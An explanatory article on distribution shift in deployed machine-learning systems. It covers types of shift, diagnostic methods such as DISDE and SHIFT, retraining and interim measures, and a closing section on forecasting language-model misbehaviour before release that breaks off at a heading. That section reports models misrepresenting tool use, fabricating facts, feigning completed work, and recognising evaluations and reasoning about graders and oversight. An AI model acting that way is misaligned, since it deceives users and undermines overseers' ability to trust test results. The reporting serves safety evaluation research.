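# Responding to distribution shift in deployed machine-learning systems: retraining and interim measures

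## What distribution shift is and what can be done about it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it processes in use. Developers usually train a model on examples with known answers, then test it on other examples from the same source. The test result predicts later performance only to the extent that later cases resemble those examples, and often they do not. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a program sold by Epic that scores hospital patients for risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals use the program, and researchers found that it performed substantially worse there than Epic had claimed. A system's performance gap is the difference between its error rates in testing and in use.

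A shift can build up over years or be present from the first day of deployment. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a startup that tried to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Patients would not differ in those ways from healthy men of the same age.

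### Covariate, label and outcome shift

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. P is the distribution of the training data. Q is the distribution of the deployment data, meaning the inputs, and where available the correct answers, that an operator collects where the system runs. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) and Q(x, y) differ. Either distribution splits into factors in two ways:

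P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. The usual types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, so Q(x) ≠ P(x) but Q(y | x) = P(y | x). The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but errors can still rise because the model learned only an approximation of the relation, fitted to the examples it had.

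Label shift is a change in how frequent each outcome is, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same: Q(y) ≠ P(y), but Q(x | y) = P(x | y). *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of diagnosing a disease from its symptoms when the disease becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. Suppose 90% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of everyone else does. If 5% of patients have flu, the probability that a feverish patient has it is about 32%. If 20% have flu, the probability is about 69%. A model trained when flu was rarer will therefore underestimate a feverish patient's risk during an epidemic.

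Outcome shift, also called concept drift, is a change in the relation between input and correct answer, so that Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). In its strict form, the mix of inputs stays the same, unlike in the flu case. The textbook's example is the American vocabulary for soft drinks, which varies by region, so a translation system's best word for the same drink depends on where the reader lives. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, calls this perhaps the hardest type of shift to adapt to, because P(y | x) is what such a model is built to estimate. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same terms to large general-purpose models.

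Real shifts often mix several types. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years on, the departure rate has risen in some states and fallen in others, so an input (the state) and the outcome have shifted together. The paper also points out that nobody can estimate the new error rate without either correct answers for the new data or an assumption about the kind of shift. In the textbook's extreme case, every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so inspecting the pictures could not reveal the shift. Methods for separating the types of shift therefore need either correct answers or assumptions.

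### When a shift raises errors

Most shifts are less dramatic. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early comparison of detection methods, notes that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how the accuracy of models for tabular data changed under 14 shifts. In the worst case, predicting the type of forest cover from terrain data, accuracy fell by 83.5 percentage points. In the best case, predicting who has a high income, it rose by 9.4 points. That shift was to data on women, fewer of whom had high incomes in that dataset, so a guess of "low income" was right more often. For seven of the 14 shifts, any loss of accuracy was less than about 4.8 points, the margin below which Nguyen and colleagues counted a shift as benign.

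They also prove a short identity that explains the spread. Let e(x, y) be 1 when the model gets a case wrong and 0 when it gets it right, and let r(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y), the factor by which a case has become more or less common. Then, provided that every case in Q was at least possible under P,

error rate under Q − error rate under P = average over P of (r − 1) · e

Wherever the model is right, e is zero and the term vanishes, so the error rate can change only if the cases the model gets wrong become more or less common. A large shift among cases it handles well does no harm, but a small shift toward cases it gets wrong can do a lot, so the distance between P and Q is a poor measure of harm.

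For this reason, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, rather than covariate shift from label shift. That seems right for alarms, but the type of shift still matters when choosing a remedy.

The overall error rate can also hide harm to a small group, because it weights each group's error rate by that group's share of cases. Suppose a group makes up 2% of cases and its error rate jumps from 8% to 48%, while the rate for all other cases stays at 8%. The overall rate rises only from 8% to 8.8%, which looks like noise in a small sample.

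Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked three risk models across 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. The accuracy of the model for pneumonia after surgery declined for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Updating the model for the whole population helped both groups but did not close the new gap between them. Overall accuracy also fell, so in this case a hospital monitoring only that figure would have detected a problem, but not the difference between groups. In the readmission model, by contrast, differences by race stayed stable while overall performance declined.

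### An invented example

In this invented example, a model screens 1,000 cases a week. Its error rate was 8% in testing but is 14% at a new site. The performance gap is 6 percentage points, or 60 extra errors a week. Each error costs $40, so the gap costs $2,400 a week. Retraining would cost $60,000, take 12 weeks and reduce the error rate to 9%.

In terms of the identity above, cases that the model gets wrong have become 1.75 times as common (14 divided by 8), and 0.75 times 8% gives the 6-point increase. We cannot tell from these figures whether the inputs, the outcome frequencies or the relation between them changed. The waiting time matters because, at 60 extra errors a week, 720 will accumulate before the retrained model is ready. Even with that model, the site will see 10 more errors a week than expected from the test.

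### Responses

Retraining means changing a model's learned parameters with new data, either by training from scratch or by fine-tuning, which continues the training of the existing model. An interim measure is any step that reduces or reveals harm from a performance gap before a retrained model is in use.

| Response | What it changes | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's parameters | Lowers the error rate if the new data fit the site |
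| Adjusting outputs | Probabilities or cut-offs, with the model left as it is | May lower the error rate |
| Operating restriction | Where, when or on which cases the system may act alone | Removes the system's errors on the excluded cases; people or another system must decide those |
| Withdrawal | Whether the system runs at all | Ends its errors, along with its correct answers |
| Failure register | What staff know about the ways the system fails | None directly |
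| Monitoring | What the operator knows about current performance | None directly |
| Disclosure | What users and regulators know | None directly |

The right way to retrain a model depends on the kind of shift, and money spent on the wrong remedy achieves little. Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether people have jobs. It was trained on data from West Virginia and was 70% accurate there, but only 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more people of the kinds the model already found difficult, its developers can give such people more weight in the West Virginia data and fit the model again. If Maryland has groups that hardly appear in the West Virginia data, the developers need survey data from those groups. If people with the same recorded characteristics are more or less likely to have jobs in Maryland, the old data may be misleading, and the developers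 need new employment data from Maryland or new input variables.

Adjusting a model's outputs takes less work than retraining it. The best-known method is recalibration, which corrects the output probabilities without changing how the model ranks cases. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* notes that a model at a new hospital may still rank patients well while its probabilities are inaccurate. It recommends recalibration in that case, with fine-tuning on a little local data as a more advanced step. Better probabilities do not guarantee fewer errors, however. When Davis and colleagues recalibrated their three models over the years, the probabilities for death and pneumonia became reliable again but accuracy did not recover. For readmission both recovered, but the model then caught a smaller share of the patients who returned to hospital than it had at the start.

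An operating restriction moves some cases away from the model. In the invented example, sending a group of difficult cases to human reviewers would immediately cut the model's error count. Whether the site makes fewer errors overall depends on how accurate the reviewers are and how many cases they can handle.

Withdrawing a model altogether goes further, but it can be temporary. Davis and colleagues describe a sepsis model that was switched off for a time early in the coronavirus pandemic, after changes in patients and their symptoms increased its alerts by 43%. EU law will make such steps compulsory in some cases. *Article 20* of the AI Act requires a provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaches the Act to immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations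 that use the system. A performance gap triggers this duty only if it puts the system in breach. The duty starts in December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and in August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The remaining measures gather information about the system. A failure register is a maintained list of the known ways a system fails, with the conditions, frequency, severity and current safeguard for each. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system after release. The paper argues that monitoring is useful because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and because findings from the field can feed into later design and testing.

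Monitoring is weakest during the label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of its correct answer, which is also when an operator most wants it. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) distinguishes the period before correct answers arrive, when it is often impossible to calculate accuracy, from the period after, when an operator can measure errors and use the same answers to retrain. In the invented example, a perfect dashboard, a full register and an honest notice to users would leave the model's error rate at 14%. They can still prevent harm if somebody acts on them, for instance by double-checking the cases marked as risky in the register.

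### Two meanings of a short timeline

People who say that there is no time to retrain may mean either of two things. The ordinary meaning is that one system is short of time, either because a contract or launch date leaves only weeks, or because new versions follow one another so fast that correct answers for one release arrive after its successor is already running. Rao and colleagues list the pace of change among the obstacles to every kind of monitoring. If the deadline is less than 12 weeks away, the retrained model in the invented example will miss it, and the site will have only interim measures until that model is ready.

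In debates about AI safety, "short timelines" instead means the expectation that much more capable AI will arrive soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One forecaster's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group shortened its forecasts slightly again in the next update. It plans to keep revising them as evidence arrives.

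Such a forecast affects retraining only indirectly, and it does not prevent the 60 extra errors in the coming week. An operator who believes it might wait for a better model instead of repairing the present one, or spend less on a repair that may soon be obsolete.

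## Finding out what changed and which cases are affected

The operator in the invented example knows that the model gets 14% of cases wrong instead of 8%, but not why. Staff should first look for a faulty data feed, which is often easy to repair. If a faulty feed does not explain the gap, they can work out the correct answers for a random sample of recent cases and compare the model's error rate on that sample with its test result. They can then estimate how much of the gap comes from each cause and each group of cases.

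### Faulty feeds and changed measurements

Most deployed models get their inputs through software that collects, matches and converts records, and a fault at any step can look like a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much each user has listened lately. This number falls when people lose interest, and more of them then cancel. It also falls when the software fails to match some users with their listening records and fills in zeros, although those users are no more likely to cancel than before. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases, but a failed match calls for a software repair, whereas a real loss of interest may call for retraining.

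Such faults seem to be common. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had more to do with running software across many computers than with machine learning. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, most of them from banks, online shops and technology firms. Data integrity problems were the dominant type of failure and came up in six of the seven groups. One team noticed only after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Neither paper measures what share of performance gaps comes from faulty data, but checking the data costs little compared with a $60,000 retraining.

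The 2026 paper by Leest and colleagues sorts the usual faults into missing values, out-of-date values, and values that the software now computes differently. Staff can compare the share of blank fields and failed matches with the share during testing, and check how old the records are. They can also run old source records through the current software, which would expose a payment code that now maps to the wrong category or an amount in the wrong currency. The correct answers also need checking, because if the company changes its definition of a lost customer, the measured error rate changes even though the model and its users are the same.

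Timing gives a further clue. Several engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) recognised data faults by a large gap between test and live accuracy immediately after launch. This is only a hint, because a model that moves to a new population can also do badly from the first day. Another clue is how widely the change has spread. In one of the 2025 focus groups, a team saw its model's outputs shift for every customer group at once, and the cause was an outage in a system that supplied the data. A national holiday, by contrast, would affect customers in one country.

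Finding a fault does not prove that it caused the gap. Leest and colleagues simulated twelve weeks of the streaming service with several faults at once and measured the model's F1 score, which combines the share of departing customers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. In week 6, many user profiles failed to match, but fixing this would have improved the score only slightly. A changed payment code did more damage. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date listening data would have lowered the score. The safest check is to rerun the model with the corrected inputs on cases with known answers and count the errors again.

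Skipping this stage can cause errors in later ones. In another simulation, the same researchers estimated the F1 score by reweighting old cases to resemble the new ones. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when listening habits had really changed, but by 0.16 after a failed match, where assuming no change would have given an error of 0.09. A failed match alters the relation between the recorded inputs and the correct answers, so it looks like outcome shift, and an operator could pay for new training data when the problem was a table that needed repair.

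### Labelling a random sample

Once the data feeds look sound, the operator must either label some deployment data, by finding the correct answer for each case, or make an assumption about the shift. Chen and colleagues assume that the outcome and a few inputs have shifted together, while the other inputs still relate to these as before. On real datasets, using this assumption reduced the error in performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard methods. But an operator cannot fully check the assumption without labelled deployment data.

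The sample should be random, because staff will overestimate the error rate if they label only the cases that users complain about, and underestimate it if they label only easy cases. Sometimes acting on a prediction makes it impossible to check. When a hospital acts on a warning that a patient may soon be readmitted, it may prevent the readmission, and then nobody learns whether the warning was right. Some teams in the 2025 focus groups dealt with this by making predictions for a small share of cases without acting on them. Others could not, because of regulation or the risk to the business.

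The number of labels needed depends on the size of the gap. In the invented example, 100 labelled cases would contain about 14 errors, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 21%. That range includes the 8% error rate from testing, so the gap could be due to chance. With 400 cases, the range narrows to about 11% to 17%, and the operator can be fairly confident that the gap is real.

The test figure must come from cases that the developers did not use for training. Models usually do better on their training examples than on new ones, even without any shift, so a figure from training data would exaggerate the gap.

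### Splitting the gap by cause

With labelled cases from both sources, the operator can use a method that Cai and colleagues call DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It estimates how much of the gap comes from changes in the inputs and how much from changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on cases with input x when the answers follow the training distribution P, and let R_Q(x) be the rate when they follow Q, the distribution in use. The test error rate is the average of R_P over the inputs in P, and the error rate in use is the average of R_Q over the inputs in Q. The two can differ because the inputs changed or because the relation between inputs and answers changed. To separate these causes, we have to change each one while holding the other fixed, which works only for inputs that occur in both datasets. If the West Virginia data contain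 nobody over 90, we can't calculate R_P for that age.

Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common under both P and Q:

S(x) ∝ P(x) · Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An input that never occurs in one of the datasets makes the numerator zero and drops out of S. The gap then has three parts:

harder mix = (average of R_P over S) − (average of R_P over P)

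changed relation = (average of R_Q over S) − (average of R_P over S)

unfamiliar inputs = (average of R_Q over Q) − (average of R_Q over S)

When we add the three parts, the averages over S cancel, leaving the error rate in use minus the error rate in testing. The part for a harder mix is large if the inputs that both datasets share are harder for the model than the typical training case. The part for a changed relation is the difference between the error rates on the same inputs under the old and new answers. The part for unfamiliar inputs is large if the model does badly on cases that are common in use but rare or absent in training.

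S is a mathematical construction, so Cai and colleagues reweight real cases instead of sampling from it directly. They train a second model, the domain classifier, to predict from the inputs alone whether a case comes from the training source or from deployment. Let c(x) be the predicted probability that a case with inputs x comes from deployment. If the datasets are equally large, c(x) estimates Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)), which is the factor that turns P(x) into S(x). Each training-source case therefore gets the weight c(x), so a case that looks nothing like deployment gets almost no weight. Each deployment case gets the weight 1 − c(x). If the datasets differ in size, the analyst divides both weights by (1 − a) · c(x) + a · (1 − c(x)), where a is the share of deployment cases in the combined data. The weighted error rate on the training-source cases then estimates the average of R_P over S,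 and the weighted error rate on the deployment cases estimates the average of R_Q over S.

Suppose, for example, that 80% of training cases concern young people and 20% older people, and that these shares are reversed in deployment. The model's error rate is 5% for young people and 25% for older people in both settings, so its overall error rate rises from 9% to 21%. The formula makes S half young and half older, with an error rate of 15%. The method therefore attributes 6 points of the 12-point gap to a harder mix, 6 to unfamiliar inputs and none to a changed relation. The zero is informative because it reflects the unchanged error rate within each age group. The even split between the other two parts comes from the definition of S, and Cai and colleagues suggest treating these parts as similar in kind.

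They tried the method on satellite images and on US census data, where they knew the main cause of each shift. The table gives each part of the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Experiment | Harder mix | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, training data only on people up to 25 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment, training data with too many people up to 25 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
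| Satellite images, standard training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, adversarial training | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

The researchers deliberately left education out of the employment model whose accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. DISDE attributed about three quarters of the accuracy gap to a change in the relation between those characteristics and employment, and the other parts were hard to distinguish from zero. An analyst who did not know about the omission could take this result as a reason to look for a missing variable. When the researchers added education and refitted the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

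In the age experiments, the inputs changed but their relation to the outcome stayed the same. A model trained only on people up to 25 was 66% accurate on the general population, and nearly all of its drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar inputs. The domain classifier relied most on age, which showed the researchers that the training data lacked older people. A new model trained on more people of all ages reached 73%.

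When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, Cai and colleagues reweighted the existing cases to match the general population and refitted the model. Accuracy rose from 69% to 80% without any new data. They present reweighting as the remedy when the mix of cases has become harder, and the part of the accuracy loss attributed to a harder mix had grown. But the part attributed to unfamiliar inputs was still more than twice as large, so an analyst who acted on the largest part alone would have collected unnecessary data. Before collecting more data, it is worth counting how many cases of the affected kind the training data already contain.

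The satellite experiment used DISDE to explain why adversarial training had failed to help. The models classified land use, with training images from before 2013 and deployment images from 2016 onwards. Adversarial training pushes a network to compute internal features that look alike for old and new images. Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to those features instead of the raw inputs. As intended, the two parts of the accuracy drop that reflect a change in inputs shrank from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the relation between the features and the correct answers became less stable, which lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, and the model was no more accurate on new images than one with standard training.

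The same calculation, with the outcome y in place of x, measures label shift. The next table lists a response for each finding.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty feed or changed definition | Repair the data and measure the gap again | Streaming users with listening time wrongly set to zero |
| Covariate shift towards hard cases that the training data contain | Reweight the existing data and refit | Too many young people in the training data |
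| Covariate shift towards cases that the training data lack | Collect and label such cases, then retrain | No one over 25 in the training data |
| Label shift | Adjust the output probabilities to the new frequencies | Flu during an epidemic |
| Outcome shift because of a missing variable | Add the variable to the existing data and refit | Education in West Virginia and Maryland |
| Outcome shift for another reason | Label enough deployment data to retrain | Names of soft drinks in a different region |

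Retraining on newly labelled deployment data is usually the most expensive response in the table. Reweighting requires little more than computing time, and obtaining a missing variable can be cheaper than obtaining a large set of new labels.

### Finding the affected subgroups

DISDE explains the average performance gap, but the gap is rarely the same size across all cases. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) typically looked for faults by comparing groups of customers or cases and then searching for what the failures had in common.

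Suppose staff at the invented site do this and find a subgroup that makes up 200 of the 1,000 weekly cases. Its error rate is 32%, while the rate for the other 800 cases is 9.5%.

| Cases | Number per week | Error rate | Errors | Errors expected at 8% | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 200 | 32% | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| All others | 800 | 9.5% | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 14% | 140 | 80 | 60 |

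A fifth of the cases accounts for 48 of the 60 extra errors and $1,920 of the $2,400 weekly cost, so an interim measure for this subgroup alone could address most of the harm even before anyone knows the cause. The subgroup should also go into the failure register.

The subgroup having become more common cannot be the only cause of the gap, because both error rates in the breakdown are now above 8%. No mixture of the two could have produced the 8% in testing, so at least one must have risen. If the test data contained many cases from the subgroup and the model handled them well, the relation may have changed, or the cases within the subgroup may have become harder. If the test data contained hardly any such cases, the inputs are unfamiliar.

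Smaller samples make such a table much less certain. A random sample of 400 cases would include about 80 from the subgroup, and the subgroup's error rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 42%, which is clearly worse than 8%. For the remaining 320 cases the range is about 6% to 13%, so the operator could not tell whether the model had become worse on them. To establish a rise from 8% to 9.5%, the operator would need nearly 1,500 labelled cases from outside the subgroup.

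Staff will not always know which subgroups to compare. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a pair of tests called SHIFT, which search for an affected subgroup and then for the variables that could explain its errors. The user chooses the smallest subgroup worth finding and a tolerance, meaning the largest rise in errors that would be acceptable. For any subgroup A, the rise has two sources:

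rise from covariate shift = (average of R_P over the cases of A in Q) − (average of R_P over the cases of A in P)

rise from outcome shift = average of (R_Q − R_P) over the cases of A in Q

For each source, SHIFT tests the hypothesis that no sufficiently large subgroup has a rise in errors above the tolerance. Rejecting it is evidence that such a subgroup exists. There are too many possible subgroups to test them all, and some would look bad by chance, so SHIFT uses part of the data to learn a rule that picks out the likely worst subgroup and the rest to test whether errors in that subgroup really rose.

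The next stage looks for an explanation that involves only a few variables, such as that the age distribution changed while everything else still depends on age as before. SHIFT flags an explanation if it is consistent with the data and could account for the rise in every subgroup to within the tolerance. A flag does not prove that the explanation is correct. When data are scarce, SHIFT will also flag many wrong explanations, so someone who knows the setting has to check them.

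Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicted who had public health insurance. They trained it on 34 census variables from Nebraska and used it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7% lower. They found harm from both covariate and outcome shift. Accuracy had fallen by 19.4% in one subgroup, which made up about half of the Louisiana data. Of five broad categories of variables, demographics could explain both kinds of harm.

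The researchers then compared ways to update the model using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen insured person above an uninsured one, where 50% is no better than chance. The original model scored 69.2% in Louisiana. Retraining for everyone on all variables raised this to 73.0%. A targeted fix, which changed predictions only for the affected subgroup and used only demographic variables, reached 74.8%. Full retraining also did harm in one subgroup, where its AUC was 41.8%, compared with 66.4% for the targeted fix. The researchers picked that subgroup because the retrained model did poorly there, so the comparison favours the targeted fix. The margins of error also overlap, both there and in the overall scores. Still, this is a good reason to check each subgroup after retraining, including those that had no problem before.

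The other study concerned a model that predicted which patients would return to hospital unexpectedly. When it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a subgroup of about two fifths of the patients. The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both covariate and outcome shift. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the test no longer detected a subgroup with a significant loss of accuracy from covariate shift.

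Initial checks can miss a changed measurement that only the statistical analysis reveals. If one variable appears to explain both kinds of shift, its definition is worth rechecking before any retraining.

### Limits of the diagnosis

These methods need a lot of data. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues gave SHIFT 8,000 labelled cases from each setting and changed the relation between inputs and answers in a single subgroup. The test detected the harm in only 56% of runs, compared with 94% for covariate shift. Two standard tests for distribution shift did worse on both tasks, so the difficulty is not specific to SHIFT. An operator with a few hundred labels can compare a handful of subgroups chosen in advance, but finding nothing in a broad search would be weak evidence that no subgroup was harmed.

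The methods also need overlap between P and Q. If every training image shows daytime and every deployment image shows night, S does not exist, and no calculation can separate a changed relation from unfamiliar inputs. The same problem can arise when each case has very many inputs, as images and documents do, because a domain classifier may then separate the datasets almost perfectly, and the estimates will rest on a few unusual cases. *MANDOLINE* (Chen et al., 2021) notes that importance weighting, which reweights old cases to resemble new ones, works poorly in both situations. The practical answer is to label more deployment data and study the errors directly.

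The type of shift depends partly on which variables were recorded. In the Maryland experiment, DISDE correctly found that the relation between the recorded inputs and employment had changed. But the underlying cause was a difference in education, which would have counted as covariate shift if education had been in the data. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a sequence of tests for credit models that have become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. It checks for a change in the composition of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining deterioration to the model itself, which is consistent with outcome shift. A missing variable or an undetected data fault could also contribute to that remaining deterioration.

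Text data can have many unrecorded variables, since people seldom state in a message who they are or why they are writing. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, argue that established methods address only the part of a shift visible in the data. The hidden part can bias both the evaluation of a language model and attempts to improve it.

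## Estimating a language model's behaviour in real use before release

The diagnostic methods above require cases from a model's deployment, so developers cannot use them before release. A developer about to replace one language model with another has no such cases for the new model, but it may have millions of conversations with the old one. OpenAI uses such conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, such as by writing hateful content or falsely claiming to have finished work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

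### Why ordinary safety tests give poor estimates

Developers usually design safety tests to provoke failures. These tests help show how badly a model can behave, but their failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. One of OpenAI's standard tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on graphic violence in 16.9% of these conversations and the rules on non-violent crime in none. In real use the two rates were similar, at 13.7 and 11.4 per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, warns that error rates on this test do not represent average use.

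Tests also cover only the failures that somebody thought to look for. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI was not tracking it at the time.

Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of the real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved homework or users trying out its abilities.

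A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested during a task. The researchers therefore used a monitor to read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, the model reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee it in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. A model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test may behave worse after release, and the test result will not show this.

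### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix the grading instructions for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
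5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Let r(X→Y) be the rate of some misbehaviour when a new model X replies to conversations taken from the deployment of an older model Y, and let r(X) be the rate once X is deployed. The forecast is that r(X) will equal r(X→Y). It will be accurate if users bring X the same mix of conversations they brought Y, and if X behaves in the simulation as it does in the real product. The same graders have to measure both rates, because a different grader could change the measured rate even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

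Williams and colleagues simulate only one reply per conversation, so they do not capture how users adapt to a new model over several turns. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned harmful content, and most of the other nine concerned misleading the user, for example by inventing the results of a search. GPT-5 did the grading.

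The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest evidence, because the researchers made the others in retrospect. They registered a first set before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered a revised set after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Nine categories had Challenging Prompts results for all four models, giving 27 changes between successive models. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

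Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero. The test therefore could not predict a change in either direction, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation's lead would be much narrower, at nine out of ten against seven out of ten. Across all the tracked categories, including those that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of changes of this size.

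Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7. The next table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
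|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misrepresent its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the rate tripled. That forecast was off by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4.

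Williams and colleagues had expected the simulation to beat a very simple forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They scored both with a standard measure of how surprising the outcome was under the forecast. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−(K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)) / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Common kinds of misbehaviour carry the most weight in this average, and the result depended heavily on one of them. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average.

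The simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is of limited use to a developer, who does not know before release which categories will change that much. However, a forecast of no change can never predict that a new model will be worse.

The simulation did better than rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, and the average difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). However, the researchers do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

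They also checked whether the audit in the third step can find new problems. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, and the audit would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The simulation also largely avoided the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. The rates at which it reasoned about being tested or overseen were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

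### Why some forecasts were far off

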